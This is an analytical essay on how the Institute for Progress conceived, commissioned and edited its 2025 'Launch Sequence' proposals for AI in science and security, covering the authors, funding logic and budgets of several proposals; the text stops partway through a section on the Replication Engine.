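# The Launch Sequence: how the Institute for Progress conceived, commissioned and edited its AI proposals

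## Why the Institute for Progress wanted a collection of AI proposals

The Launch Sequence is a collection of proposals for projects that would use artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up science or would protect against dangers that AI may bring. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a non-partisan think tank in Washington, D.C., launched it on 11 August 2025 with a foreword and fifteen proposals by invited authors. A sixteenth, on giving AI developers access to far more data, followed on 23 September. Each proposal describes a single project, such as a database of a million peptides for finding new antibiotics or a program to rewrite insecure open-source software. IFP wrote mainly for the US government at first. In January 2026, it opened the collection to ideas from anyone.

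Nearly all the public information about why IFP wanted the collection comes from IFP itself, with a few facts from the offices of two US senators.

### The institute and its technology program

IFP works on innovation policy, the rules and funding that determine how quickly new science and technology arrive. Its *Team* page lists five areas: metascience (how science itself is funded and organised), high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology. IFP picks issues it considers important, tractable and neglected, meaning that success would matter, there is a chance to make progress now, and few other people are already working on the problem.

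The same page lists four philanthropic funders: the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation. The page is undated, but its staff list is consistent with 2025. IFP takes no donations from corporations or foreign governments, so AI companies cannot pay it directly for proposals about AI. Foundations have priorities too, and the page lists Matt Clancy, an Open Philanthropy employee, as one of IFP's non-resident senior fellows. But IFP describes the vast majority of its support as unrestricted, so its own staff can choose its projects. IFP does not give amounts there or say who paid for The Launch Sequence.

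The collection belongs to the emerging-technology program under Tim Fist. Fist (2025) told a House subcommittee on 8 April 2025 that IFP had a research partnership with the National Science Foundation (NSF) on improving how the agency makes grants. IFP's *Emerging Technology* page lists the program's other work, including October 2023 testimony on where federal funding for AI research could "go the furthest" and a series, begun in June 2024, on building AI data centres in the United States. In April 2025 the program argued for closing a gap in export controls on AI chips, and it returned to chip sales to China that October and December.

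### From government filings to "AI Moonshots"

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the office that coordinates federal computing research published a request for information, inviting the public to send in facts and policy ideas for the coming AI Action Plan. IFP dated its reply 15 March and posted it on its website two days later (IFP, 2025).

One of the reply's six parts asked for "R&D moonshots", large research efforts with a defined technical goal. IFP began from an obvious objection: private firms were already spending enormous sums on AI, so why should the government add to them? Its answer was that the amount of money matters less than what it buys. Companies had made models far more capable, without comparable gains in making them reliable, understandable and secure. IFP recommended four projects:

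- a "grand challenge" in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, paid for through prizes and through advance promises to buy methods that work
- a prize for chip and server enclosures that resist physical tampering, with related work on security standards
- a joint effort by the Department of Defense, its research agency DARPA and the NSF to make formal verification practical at scale, that is, to prove mathematically that software is free of bugs
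- a pilot data centre run by the Department of Defense and able to withstand routine attacks from the most capable state hackers.

IFP did not give a budget or name a leader for any of these, and it did not mention a planned collection. Any link between the March reply and The Launch Sequence is therefore inferred from their shared subjects.

*Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025), which IFP filed on 3 June in response to OSTP's April request for views on a national plan for AI research, is much more explicit. It repeated the calls for interpretability, hardware security and a secure research cluster, and added proposals for science. IFP now proposed "X-Labs", independent research institutions that would each receive $10 million to $50 million a year in flexible funding. By comparison, it put the standard National Institutes of Health grant at about $600,000 in total over three to five years. The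 pilot would take roughly 1% of the science agencies' existing budgets. IFP also asked for $350 million over five years for the peptide database. One automated set-up can make and test 8,000 peptides every two weeks, according to IFP, which works out at a million in a little under five years.

In the same filing, IFP announced that it was working with outside experts on a set of "AI Moonshots" to be published in July, and previewed twelve of them. All but "A Stargate Project for Biology" appeared in The Launch Sequence, some under new titles, though publication was delayed until August. X-Labs and the peptide database also became proposals, so thirteen of the collection's sixteen had appeared in the filing in some form. IFP also reused the filing's opening argument in the foreword, in places almost word for word.

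The four March projects fared differently on the way:

| March 2025 | June 2025 | Closest proposal in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Repeated, at the scale of the Human Genome Project | None with interpretability in its title or subtitle |
| Hardware security | Repeated, with checks on where chips are and what they are running | *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* |
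| Formally verified software | No separate item | *The Infinity Project* |
| Secure data centre | Repeated, as a test range for researchers and startups | *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* |

The pairings in the last column rest on subject matter. IFP has not published an account of how one became the other.

### The American Science Acceleration Project

A second audience for the proposals was in Congress. RealClearPolicy's *America's Innovation Slowdown Is in Crisis* (2025) records that Senators Martin Heinrich (Democrat, New Mexico) and Mike Rounds (Republican, South Dakota) announced the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP) on 14 March 2025. The project aims to make US science ten times faster by 2030. An endorsement from the Computing Research Association (CRA, 2025) confirms that the project was public that month. *American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP)*, from Senator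 Heinrich's office, sets out five pillars (data, computing, AI, collaboration and process) and lists IFP among many endorsing organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The senators' offices then published their own request for information, the *ASAP Request for Information*, with a deadline of 30 June. Senator Heinrich's office announced it in *Heinrich, Rounds Seeking Public Input on Initiative to Accelerate Advancements in American Science*, which gave the public 60 days to reply and promised that the feedback would guide legislation. The announcement is undated, but the deadline means the window probably opened around the start of May. One of the request's ten questions asked for "grand challenge" problems, if possible with a measurable target such as cutting the time to bring a drug to market from ten years to one. A set of short, concrete project proposals suits such a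 question well.

IFP sent in its proposals, according to a footnote in the open call of January 2026 that doesn't date the submission. The senators' deadline fell six weeks before the collection came out, but the two offices allowed respondents to update their answers afterward. IFP may have sent drafts in June, finished texts in August, or both. The offices promised to keep responses private, so outsiders can't check what they received.

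The other piece of evidence is a statement on the collection's main page, IFP's *The Launch Sequence*, in which Heinrich thanks IFP because it "has coordinated the development of AI Moonshot proposals to help guide ASAP's efforts". The name matches the June filing, and the wording indicates that Heinrich, one of ASAP's two sponsors, saw the work as a contribution to the project. However, the statement is an undated endorsement on IFP's own website, and it does not say that the senators asked for the proposals. IFP was already recommending moonshots in a letter dated one day after ASAP's launch, so ASAP is unlikely to be the source of the idea and more plausibly gave IFP an audience and a deadline.

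It is less clear what ASAP has done with the material. Senator Rounds's office, in *Rounds Introduces Legislation to Expedite Scientific Research on Diseases*, describes the Homestake AI Act as the first bill to draw on ASAP feedback. Ripon Advance's *Rounds sponsors bipartisan Homestake AI Act to speed cures for myriad diseases* (2026) dates the bill to 15 July 2026. The bill would create a pilot program at the Department of Energy to collect and sequence biological samples from unusual locations, a project that is not in the 2025 collection.

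### The argument of the foreword

IFP gives its reasons most fully in the foreword to *Preparing for Launch*, written by Fist, Tao Burga and Tim Hwang, who also brought the proposals together. In August 2025 the foreword introduced ideas "to accelerate AI for science and security", but IFP has since edited it, and the current version on the website introduces ideas "to prepare the world for advanced AI". The newer wording leaves room for projects outside science and security, and the open call later invited some.

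The argument starts from market failure, in which private firms don't build something valuable, or don't build it soon enough, because they can't profit from it. IFP sees two such problems in AI. The first is that benefits may come late, because firms have little reason to fund a tool that checks whether published studies hold up, a treatment nobody can patent, or basic neuroscience with no product in view. The second is that AI may create dangers that industry has too little incentive to remove. A coding agent that raises productivity can also search a power company's software for weaknesses, and much of the harm from a successful attack would fall on people who never dealt with the agent's maker. The foreword puts technical work on AI misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) at about 2% of AI papers and roughly $100 million a year.

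Several obstacles listed in the foreword are failures of government rather than of markets: slow drug approval, environmental objections to clean-energy projects, research data stuck in old agency computers, and grant paperwork that takes up almost half of a lead researcher's time. Most of these require changes in rules and procedures, not more money, which helps explain why so much of a collection about AI is about how agencies work.

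The authors think technology is path-dependent, so where and in what order inventions arrive can matter as much as which inventions arrive. They expect this to be especially true of AI. General-purpose models can go in many directions, and many harmful uses have a protective counterpart, since the skill that finds a hole in a program also serves to patch it. Progress is fastest where data are plentiful, so whoever supplies data or money early can change whether the harmful or the protective use comes first. For example, a bug-finding tool can do damage if attackers get it first, but if defenders get it a year earlier, they can close many of the holes in time.

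Fist and colleagues support the claim that governments can steer technology with three episodes from US history.

The foreword uses nuclear weapons as its example of holding a technology back. President Roosevelt classified fission research in 1942, and the United States later built its policy around limiting the spread of the bomb. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might have nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. Two countries acquired them in that period, and the foreword counts four more since. The Human Genome Project is its example of "selective acceleration". Public money built shared tools and data for reading genes, which helped prevent broad private patents on the raw sequences. Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's Covid-19 vaccine program, is the example of speeding up a defence. It combined purchase commitments with faster regulation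 and produced a vaccine in nine months, which the foreword puts at more than ten times the normal speed.

These three cases show that steering is possible, but they are little evidence of how often it works, because the foreword includes no failed attempts. The nuclear example also fits poorly in an argument about developing technologies in a safe order, since the secrecy of 1942 served a crash program to build the weapon. In all three cases, the state was dealing with something fairly specific. The authors acknowledge that general-purpose AI is different and will need a mix of strategies.

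Four principles for choosing that mix follow.

The longest concerns the "jagged frontier", the uneven way in which AI improves across fields. The authors expect rapid progress where knowledge is easy to turn into text or other data a model can process, answers are quick to check, and results are quick to put to use. Much of programming meets all these conditions, while progress in particle physics has to wait for accelerators. Planners can use this pattern to guess which dangers will come first and to avoid acting too soon. Formally verifying all the software in critical infrastructure would have been very expensive in 2025, so the authors advised measuring AI's progress at the task and fixing slow government procurement in the meantime. Early signs of a dangerous ability, perhaps from tests inside an AI company, would give planners time to prepare, which the authors call an "adaptation buffer".

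Another principle is to count the harm done by stalled progress. The authors cite the global health grantmaker Jacob Trefethen, who lists achievable medical technologies, including vaccines for malaria and adult tuberculosis, that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year. A policy that weighs only the risks of new technology leaves out the people harmed by delay.

They also want scientific institutions redesigned, and X-Labs is a response to two problems with current grants. Researchers can wait up to 20 months for a grant, a delay that will waste far more work than it does now if they come to manage teams of AI systems that produce and test ideas quickly. Small grants to individual professors also do not pay for computing clusters or engineering teams.

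The last principle is to adapt to uncertainty while trying to reduce it. The foreword notes that graphics chips grew out of video games and that the design behind today's language models grew out of Google's work on search. Few people could have planned either. This history also weakens the foreword's own case, because putting technologies in the right order requires guessing which will come next. The foreword proposes better measurement, which should work tolerably for abilities that show up in tests before release but much less well for surprises like these. Uncertainty also gives the foreword a political reason for a collection that covers both science and security. It notes that the CHIPS and Science Act won support from national security circles and from advocates of basic research because it served both, and it recommends the same pairing for AI.

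### Two borrowed ideas

The concern with order comes from differential technology development, the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. IFP accepts this logic but argues that it is incomplete, because in its original form it considers only the risks of new technology and doesn't address diseases that already kill people. IFP therefore extends the strategy to what it calls humanitarian R&D, which explains proposals such as the peptide database that don't defend against an AI threat. The extension also makes selection harder, because IFP can no longer rank projects by risk alone and needs some way to weigh a new antibiotic against a safer data centre. The foreword offers no way to do this beyond its entry conditions, which are that markets are unlikely to deliver the project, that it can be finished or set up by 2030, and that advances in AI make it more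 pressing.

The Launch Sequence takes a remedy from defensive accelerationism, an idea that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set out in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". Buterin worried that new technology could cause disaster, and that the response to it could too, if fear led people to give sweeping control to a few. His answer was to build defences quickly while avoiding central control. IFP also wants to build defences quickly, but it follows him less closely on avoiding central control, since the foreword gives the leading role to one government and describes export controls on chips as a crucial tool.

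### Licensing and other top-down rules

IFP disagrees with part of the AI safety community. Fist and colleagues describe many of that community's proposals as relying on "brittle, top-down control", such as a licensing regime for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They treat the criticism of such schemes as sound and argue for it only briefly. Their argument is that if dangerous abilities soon become cheap and widely available, licensing a few large developers will not protect people from everyone else who has those abilities, and society will need vaccines, patched software and disease monitoring regardless. They think safety researchers, out of an instinct to prevent spread, have neglected defences that would still work in such a world.

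The foreword does not quote or answer a defender of licensing, who could draw a good reply from IFP's own material. Defences take time to develop and install, and a rule that delays the release of a dangerous model can provide that time, so licensing can help put defences in place first, as IFP wants. The foreword comes close to conceding this point on biology. It says that parts of the field favour the attacker and that protective technologies will roll out slowly compared with the worst pandemics. It therefore supports limiting the spread of some capabilities, with checks on the companies that make DNA to order. Those checks are top-down rules, as are export controls and the nuclear policy that the foreword counts as a success.

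The March filing strengthens the reply. In it, IFP explained that AI companies underinvest in security because they are racing each other, and a company that pays for full protection against state hackers risks falling behind. The standard solution to that problem is a rule that binds every competitor. Research funding makes protection cheaper but doesn't require anyone to adopt it.

Regulation can also help a technology to spread. In *Ten times faster is not 10 times better*, an editorial on ASAP, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study wrote that "accelerated science must also be regulated science" (Nelson, 2025). Nelson argued that American drug companies succeed because of strict safety standards, since approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives others a reason to trust their products. The foreword calls the FDA's process "needlessly onerous". Both can be partly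 right, as a process may earn trust and still take longer than it needs to. Nelson was writing about science in general, but the point about trust would carry over to licences for AI models.

The diffusion argument counts against computing thresholds as a main defence, but not against top-down rules in general, several of which IFP itself recommends. In March, IFP's alternative for the security problem was a bargain in which the government would speed up permits for very large data centres in special zones, and firms that built there would accept strict security requirements. The arrangement would place no requirements on companies that built elsewhere.

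## Who wrote and edited the sixteen proposals

Twenty-two people wrote the sixteen proposals. Ten worked alone and twelve worked in pairs. A smaller group around IFP organised, edited and designed the collection. The foreword names them all, but IFP has published little about how it found the authors or how much its editors changed their texts.

### The organisers and editors

Fist, Burga and Hwang write in IFP's foreword that they "pulled together" the proposals. Neither the foreword nor the collection's main page lists an editor for the whole collection.

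Fist was IFP's Director of Emerging Technology Policy. The undated *Team* page and IFP's newsletter *IFP Update* (2025) for September, the month after the launch, both give him that title. Hwang was a Senior Technology Fellow. Burga was a Technology Fellow who had previously worked on policy for computing power at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. His IFP staff profile, *Tao Burga*, lists the March and June filings, the foreword and the open call among his publications, so at least one of the three organisers contributed to every stage that IFP has documented.

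In the acknowledgements, the three thank Emma Kumleben, Santi Ruiz and Beez Africa for editing, and Africa and Emma Steinhobel for design. They thank them right after thanking all the authors, which suggests that the editors worked on the proposals as well as the foreword, but they don't specify who edited what. Africa was IFP's Assistant Editor. Ruiz was its Senior Editor by September 2025 and also ran Statecraft, IFP's series of policy interviews.

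Kumleben's and Steinhobel's positions are harder to establish. Neither appears on IFP's *Team* page, but that page also omits Ruiz and IFP co-founder Caleb Watney, so their absence does not show that they worked outside IFP.

Eight more people gave feedback: Watney, Alec Stapp, Saif Khan, Jonah Weinbaum, Ari Kagan, Arushi Gupta, Ben Schifman and Alexandra Bates. Khan and Weinbaum were technology fellows at IFP, and the *Team* page refers possible donors to "Caleb or Alec", evidently Watney and Stapp. At least half of the eight therefore belonged to IFP. Watney also wrote the proposal on X-Labs.

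A few traces of the editing survive. In an early PDF of the foreword, Fist and colleagues call the proposal on repeating published studies "The Verification Engine". It came out as *The Replication Engine*, so somebody changed the title after the organisers had written about it. IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025), the proposal on patching software with AI, ends by recommending *The Great Refactor* as a complement, so its author or an editor must have known about the other proposal before either came out. We can't tell much from these details about how heavily IFP edited the arguments or checked the figures.

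IFP's only direct comment on the subject came later, in a footnote to the open call. IFP promised to put many more resources into vetting and refining proposals than it had in the past, because it now wanted plans ready for funders to use. The 2025 checks were therefore lighter than the ones IFP thought it needed a few months later, but given its stated reason, the footnote is not an admission that they had failed.

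### The authors

The foreword names the authors but not their employers. The affiliations below come from the open call, the *Team* page, OpenMined's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI Through Attribution-Based Control*, and IFP's author profiles *Miles Brundage*, *Maxwell Tabarrok* and *Ruxandra Teslo*. A date in brackets marks an affiliation that IFP gave in January 2026, five months after the launch. A dash means that none of these pages gives an employer.

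| Proposal | Authors | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| **Science** | | |
| *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* | Séb Krier, Zhengdong Wang | – |
| *Using X-Labs to Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* | Caleb Watney | IFP |
| *The Replication Engine* | Abel Brodeur, Bruno Barbarioli | Institute for Replication (2026) |
| *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* | Charles Yang | – |
| *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* | Andrew Trask, Lacey Strahm | OpenMined |
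| *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works* | Ben Reinhardt | – |
| *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* | Adam Marblestone, Andrew Payne | Payne: E11 Bio (2026) |
| *A Million-Peptide Database to Defeat Antibiotic Resistance* | Maxwell Tabarrok | Harvard Business School, doctoral student |
| *Biotech's Lost Archive* | Ruxandra Teslo | Genomics researcher, University of Cambridge |
| **Security** | | |
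| *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* | Simon Grimm | Nucleic Acid Observatory (2026) |
| *Operation Patchlight* | Miles Brundage | Independent; non-resident fellow at IFP |
| *The Great Refactor* | Herbie Bradley, Girish Sastry | – |
| *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* | Sella Nevo | RAND (2026) |
| *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* | Evan Miyazono | – |
| *The Infinity Project* | Patrick Shafto | DARPA (2026) |
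| *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* | Nora Ammann, David "davidad" Dalrymple | – |

The table lists affiliations for twelve of the twenty-two authors. Seven worked for research organisations such as RAND and OpenMined, two for universities, one for the government (Shafto, at the defence research agency DARPA) and one for IFP itself, while Brundage worked independently. IFP wrote in January 2026 that the authors at these research organisations and at DARPA were "continuing" to build their solutions, so most of them probably already worked there in August 2025. Teslo's position that month is less certain, because Roots of Progress' undated biography, *Ruxandra Teslo*, describes her as a doctoral student, while IFP's later profile gives her the title of doctor.

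None of the twelve worked for an AI company, although Brundage had earlier led policy research at OpenAI. Ten authors have no listed employer, which could change that count considerably, so the listings don't show how much of the collection came from people inside the industry.

Brundage was probably a non-resident senior fellow at IFP when his proposal came out. IFP uses that title for established experts who advise its staff and work with them on projects. The *Team* page lists him as one but does not include Zach Liscow, whose appointment to the same kind of post IFP announced in its September 2025 newsletter, so the page is probably older than the newsletter. The page has gaps, so this is not certain. Brundage's later profile still lists the fellowship, alongside a new job as head of a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

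### The late sixteenth proposal

*16 Concrete, Ambitious AI Project Proposals for Science and Security* (alejoacelas, 2025), posted on an online forum on the day of the launch, listed the foreword and fifteen proposals. The missing proposal, by Trask and Strahm, describes a method that would let data owners decide which AI predictions their data support. IFP published it on 23 September, just over six weeks after the launch.

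IFP had planned for the proposal from the start. The early PDF of the foreword lists it as forthcoming, and the current web version still does. In the foreword, the organisers say that it would solve a problem of data "scarcity", whereas IFP now describes the problem on the collection's main page as data "accessibility". OpenMined insists in its announcement that the problem is not scarcity, because the world has plenty of data that its owners won't share. The authors or editors may have sharpened the argument during those weeks, or the organisers may have described it loosely in the foreword. IFP has not given a reason for the delay.

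### Recruitment by invitation

IFP says in the open call that it "invited" the authors, whom it describes as some of the sharpest people working on these topics. The forum notice calls them "guest authors". No public account describes how IFP approached them, whether it paid them, how many drafts they wrote or who declined. In the open call, IFP offers new authors an honorarium but does not mention one for the 2025 authors. OpenMined's announcement describes the proposal but not how it came about.

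Some authors' earlier work helps to fill the gap, and Tabarrok's case is the best documented. In late 2024 Hwang ran an open competition in his newsletter, Macroscience, for short papers on failures in how science works. Tabarrok proposed a million-peptide database in a paper that Macroscience published on 13 December. IFP republished it on 27 January 2025 as *How Scientific Incentives Stalled the Fight Against Antibiotic Resistance*. By May, Tabarrok (2025) had made the same case in a British biology magazine, in *Harnessing the power of peptides*. Hwang, one of the three organisers, had therefore known the idea for about eight months when the proposal came out in August.

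Other authors were familiar to IFP. Teslo co-wrote its December 2024 series on reforming clinical trials. Tabarrok wrote for IFP as early as July 2023, about how two federal agencies funded research during the pandemic. Watney helped found the institute, so "invited" doesn't describe his part in the collection well. With Brundage, that makes four authors who probably had direct ties to IFP before the launch. Others may have had ties that left no public record.

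Marblestone's connection was older and less direct. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, worked with him and Sam Rodriques on a new type of research organisation, then built on that work in a joint project with IFP soon after IFP's launch. In 2025 Marblestone co-wrote a proposal, and Rodriques, by then head of the AI research nonprofit FutureHouse, supplied an endorsement for the main page. Daniel Correa, the federation's chief executive, also supplied an endorsement. IFP lists him as an external board member on its *Team* page but does not mention this beside his endorsement.

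### The 2022 accelerator

The joint project was a course for people with policy ideas. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Progress Studies Policy Accelerator* (2022), 18 contributors spent seven weeks designing and revising proposals, sought comments from veteran policymakers, and published memos that the government could act on. The seven memos shown with the announcement are dated from November 2021 to January 2022. They cover topics such as prizes for pandemic vaccines, ageing research and a national system of laboratory schools, and none has AI in its title.

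The accelerator used an early version of the same method. It helped people with ideas write for government and published the results as a set. One memo, "Fund Organizations, Not Projects", argued for a portfolio of independent research organisations, an idea close to X-Labs, more than three years before Watney's proposal.

The 2025 collection had a single theme and a looser timetable. Work was under way by the June preview, almost ten weeks before the first fifteen proposals came out, compared with seven weeks for the accelerator. Perhaps more importantly, the federation included advice from experienced policymakers in its process. The 2025 foreword lists reviewers but not whether any had worked in government, though some may have. A former official's view of which agency could run a project, and under what authority, would have been an especially useful check on proposals addressed mainly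 to the US government.

The accelerator is a poor test of open recruitment, though, because the federation does not explain how it chose the 18 contributors. It also does not report what happened to their memos, so readers cannot tell which method produced better proposals.

### Invitation or open competition

By inviting authors in 2025, IFP saved the time that an open competition would have needed for advertising, reading and rejection. Less than five months passed between the March filing, which only sketched its four moonshots, and a collection of fifteen full proposals. IFP could also choose the subjects first and then look for suitable authors, which would have helped it produce the mix of science and security that the foreword recommends. The final collection had nine proposals on science and seven on security.

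IFP also gained authors who knew the practical difficulties of their projects. Nevo, Grimm and Payne each wrote about their own work: Nevo on protecting AI systems from state hackers, Grimm on detecting pathogens by sequencing genetic material, and Payne on cheaper ways to map the brain. A generalist with a good idea would have struggled to supply the same detail in a few months.

But that expertise brings a conflict of interest. Eight of the twenty-two authors worked for organisations that were already developing what they proposed, and some of those organisations could gain if the government followed the advice. OpenMined is fairly open about this. It argues that only government can bring the necessary parties together, and says in the same announcement that it has spent nearly a decade developing the technology the plan would need. Its argument may still be right, and people who believe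 in a technology tend to work on it. But a funder would also want to hear from someone who knows the field and has no stake in the decision. An open competition attracts interested parties too, but it can bring in rival plans for the same problem.

The other drawback is a narrower pool of authors. IFP could invite only people it knew or could find, and it has not published a list of candidates or the reasons for its choices. Readers can't tell whether the sixteen proposals were chosen over many others or were simply the ones that authors agreed to write and then finished. The forum notice said readers might recognise several of the authors, which suggests the circle was small.

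Tabarrok's proposal is the best evidence in the collection for seeking ideas beyond recognized experts. He was an economics student writing about antibiotics, and a search for peptide experts would probably have missed him. Hwang's open request, which cost little to run, brought in his proposal. This is only one case, though, and Tabarrok was not a complete stranger to IFP, since he had already written for it.

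## What a proposal had to contain

Near the end of the foreword, IFP sets out three conditions that the projects share: each is unlikely to happen by default given existing commercial incentives, could be achieved or fully set up by 2030, and is particularly important because of rapid advances in AI.

IFP presents these conditions as a description of the finished collection. It has not published any instructions to the 2025 authors, so it is unclear whether they wrote with the conditions in mind or the organisers drew up the conditions afterwards.

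All three conditions are loose. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a project, so its author has to argue from incentives. "Fully set up" is a much easier standard to meet than "achieved", since a laboratory that opens in 2029 passes even if its first useful result comes in 2035. An author can link a project to AI either by arguing that it would counter a danger AI may create or by arguing that AI may make possible something people have wanted for years. IFP sets no condition on cost or on the chance of success.

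### Building something or changing how science works

IFP files nine proposals under science and seven under security. The two categories correspond to the two problems in the foreword, late benefits and neglected dangers. On the collection's main page, IFP also divides the science proposals into "object-level" projects and projects that would restructure how science works. It doesn't say which proposals belong to which group, but most are easy to place.

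The peptide database is a concrete project with a target size, and anyone could check whether the government had built it. X-Labs would instead change who receives federal research money and for how long. In the collection, IFP proposes 25 of these labs with seven-year awards, and would let at most 70% of them renew. IFP's *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025) proposes a new federal program office that would commission challenges and tests to steer AI towards public goals.

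Reforms of this second kind are harder to judge. The value of a new funding system depends on what the labs later discover, which could take a decade to learn, and someone would still have to estimate what the same money would have produced as ordinary grants. *The Replication Engine* belongs to both groups because it proposes building software and changing what federal agencies require of the researchers they fund.

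### The common form

Seven of the proposals, compared in the table below, share four headings: summary, motivation, solution and further resources. They run from roughly 2,000 to 3,500 words, including appendices. Fourteen of the sixteen subtitles in the collection begin with "How to" and the other two with "How". At least one of the sixteen was probably a late change, because the downloadable version of *Biotech's Lost Archive*, by Teslo, is titled *The Forgotten Files Project* and has the subtitle "Fueling AI with the lost knowledge of biotech failures".

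Two older ideas changed emphasis when they entered the collection. In the title of his earlier paper, Tabarrok blamed scientific incentives for a stalled fight, but in the new subtitle he promises to explain how to build the database. Watney had asked for 20 labs in *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*. In the later version he asks for 25 and bases his case on what AI research needs.

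All seven proposals include a reason why the market will not do the work, though the reasons differ:

- In IFP's *A Million-Peptide Database to Defeat Antibiotic Resistance* (2025), the difficulty is that anyone can copy a public dataset for free, so a company could not recover the cost of making it.
- In *Operation Patchlight*, the Institute for Progress points out that one ransomware attack can earn a criminal millions, while the benefit of a repaired library spreads thinly over everyone who uses it.
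- In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, IFP argues that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages their models.
- In *Biotech's Lost Archive*, IFP argues that no drug company gains by releasing its own regulatory files, although a shared library of them would be very valuable.
- Bradley and Sastry, in *The Great Refactor*, blame a lack of coordination among the many companies that depend on the same free software.
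- Brodeur and Barbarioli, in *The Replication Engine*, expect no publisher to pay for a checking system whose benefits go to all of science.
- In the X-Labs proposal, IFP argues that most company research now serves short-term product development, while many uses of AI in science produce shared benefits or lie years away from a saleable product.

Budgets, timetables and responsible bodies vary far more.

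| Proposal | Cost | Time | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Biotech's Lost Archive* | About $2.5 million | Not given | A new fund, with public or charitable money |
| *The Replication Engine* | $10 million for a pilot | 3 years, then wider adoption to year 10 | NSF |
| *The Great Refactor* | About $100 million | 3–5 years | A new nonprofit, with federal and industry money |
| *A Million-Peptide Database* | Under $350 million | Under 5 years | An institute of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) |
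| *X-Labs* | $1.75–8.75 billion (25 labs at $10–50 million a year) | 7 years | NSF, NIH and Department of Energy |
| *Operation Patchlight* | $2.4 billion, plus cheap or free AI from companies | 3 years | Federal government, working with AI companies and nonprofits |
| *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* | No total; tens of billions for full-scale data centres | 2–3 years for the main push | White House and many agencies |

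The peptide proposal is the most specific about who should act. It names the director of one NIH institute, Jon Lorsch, and lists what he has the authority to do, such as approving the concept and allocating money from the grants budget. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* would require the White House to coordinate the Pentagon, intelligence agencies, the Department of Commerce and others, although many of the recommended steps could go ahead separately.

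The cost estimates differ in quality too. For *Biotech's Lost Archive*, Teslo multiplied the price of two drug files sold in one bankruptcy, $25,000 each, by 100 files. The total covers the purchases but not the lawyers and data engineers Teslo also wants the fund to hire. Bradley and Sastry's estimate lists every position.

### The Great Refactor

Programs written in C and C++ can read or overwrite parts of a computer's memory that they should not, and attackers exploit these mistakes to steal data or take control. Bradley and Sastry attribute around 70% of vulnerabilities in such programs to memory errors. One such error, Heartbleed, affected at least half a million servers in 2014 and cost an estimated $500 million or more to clean up. Volunteers maintain much of the code at risk. Dnsmasq, a networking program found in many home routers, had one main maintainer when researchers disclosed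 serious flaws in it in 2017.

The programming language Rust prevents most of these errors by checking how a program uses memory before it runs. Rewriting old code in Rust by hand is slow and expensive, so Bradley and Sastry want AI to do the translation. They aim to convert 100 million lines of widely used open-source code before 2030.

The proposal on memory-safe software would give the job of translating code to a focused research organisation, a temporary nonprofit with a single technical goal. It favoured this over a new DARPA program or a team inside government because the nonprofit could recruit freely, take private money and change course as AI improved. Staff would choose important but under-resourced libraries, translate them into memory-safe code, check the results and persuade maintainers to switch. The government would also change its purchasing guidelines to favour memory-safe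 software.

The itemised budget comes to $98.15 million over five years. A staff of 43 accounts for $69.9 million and AI services for $5 million. Another $10 million would go to open-source maintainers, $5 million to outside security testing and rewards for finding bugs, and the rest to overheads. Bradley and Sastry are less clear about who pays. In their summary they ask the US government for $100 million, but in their list of government actions they ask for $50–75 million, with companies contributing 30–40% of the total.

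The plan would cost about a dollar a line. In a conference keynote, Wallach (2026) cited an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. The plan therefore relies on AI to cut costs roughly a thousandfold.

Bradley and Sastry support this with the rapid progress of coding agents and the use of Rust at Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They add that memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities in six years. That is good evidence for Rust but weaker evidence for mass translation by AI, since Wallach describes the Android work as incremental rewriting of sensitive code over several years. Contractors on TRACTOR, DARPA's program for translating C into Rust, were more cautious about relying on AI alone. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* reported that purely AI-based rewriting produced unpredictable invented output and code that would not compile. Intel's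 *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a tool in which a language model does the core translation but does not control the overall strategy.

The claimed benefit also depends on how common memory vulnerabilities are in the translated code, a rate that Bradley and Sastry neither state nor defend. They expect savings of about $2 billion, assuming that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, at $4.8 million per incident, and that each vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix. On those figures, one vulnerability costs $27,000 on average, so saving $2 billion would require about 74,000 of them in the translated code, or one in every 1,350 lines.

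Checking is the weakest part of the plan. The budget covers fifteen Rust engineers to validate translations, so each would have to approve more than 5,000 lines every working day for five years. Automated tests would have to do nearly all of the checking, and the authors concede that even extensive tests may not prove that a translated program behaves the same as the original. They hope to choose libraries with good tests and few maintainers. Such libraries are probably uncommon, because overworked volunteers often put off writing tests.

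Even a correct translation protects nobody until people install it. Bradley and Sastry say that their plan doesn't solve the problem of old software staying in use, and that attackers would turn to other methods, such as tricking staff.

### The Replication Engine

Brodeur and Barbarioli start from the poor record of published research. They cite a large psychology project that replicated only a third to a half of the studies it tested, and an estimate that unreliable preclinical research misdirects $28 billion of biomedical spending. They argue that human checkers can't keep up with three million new papers a year.

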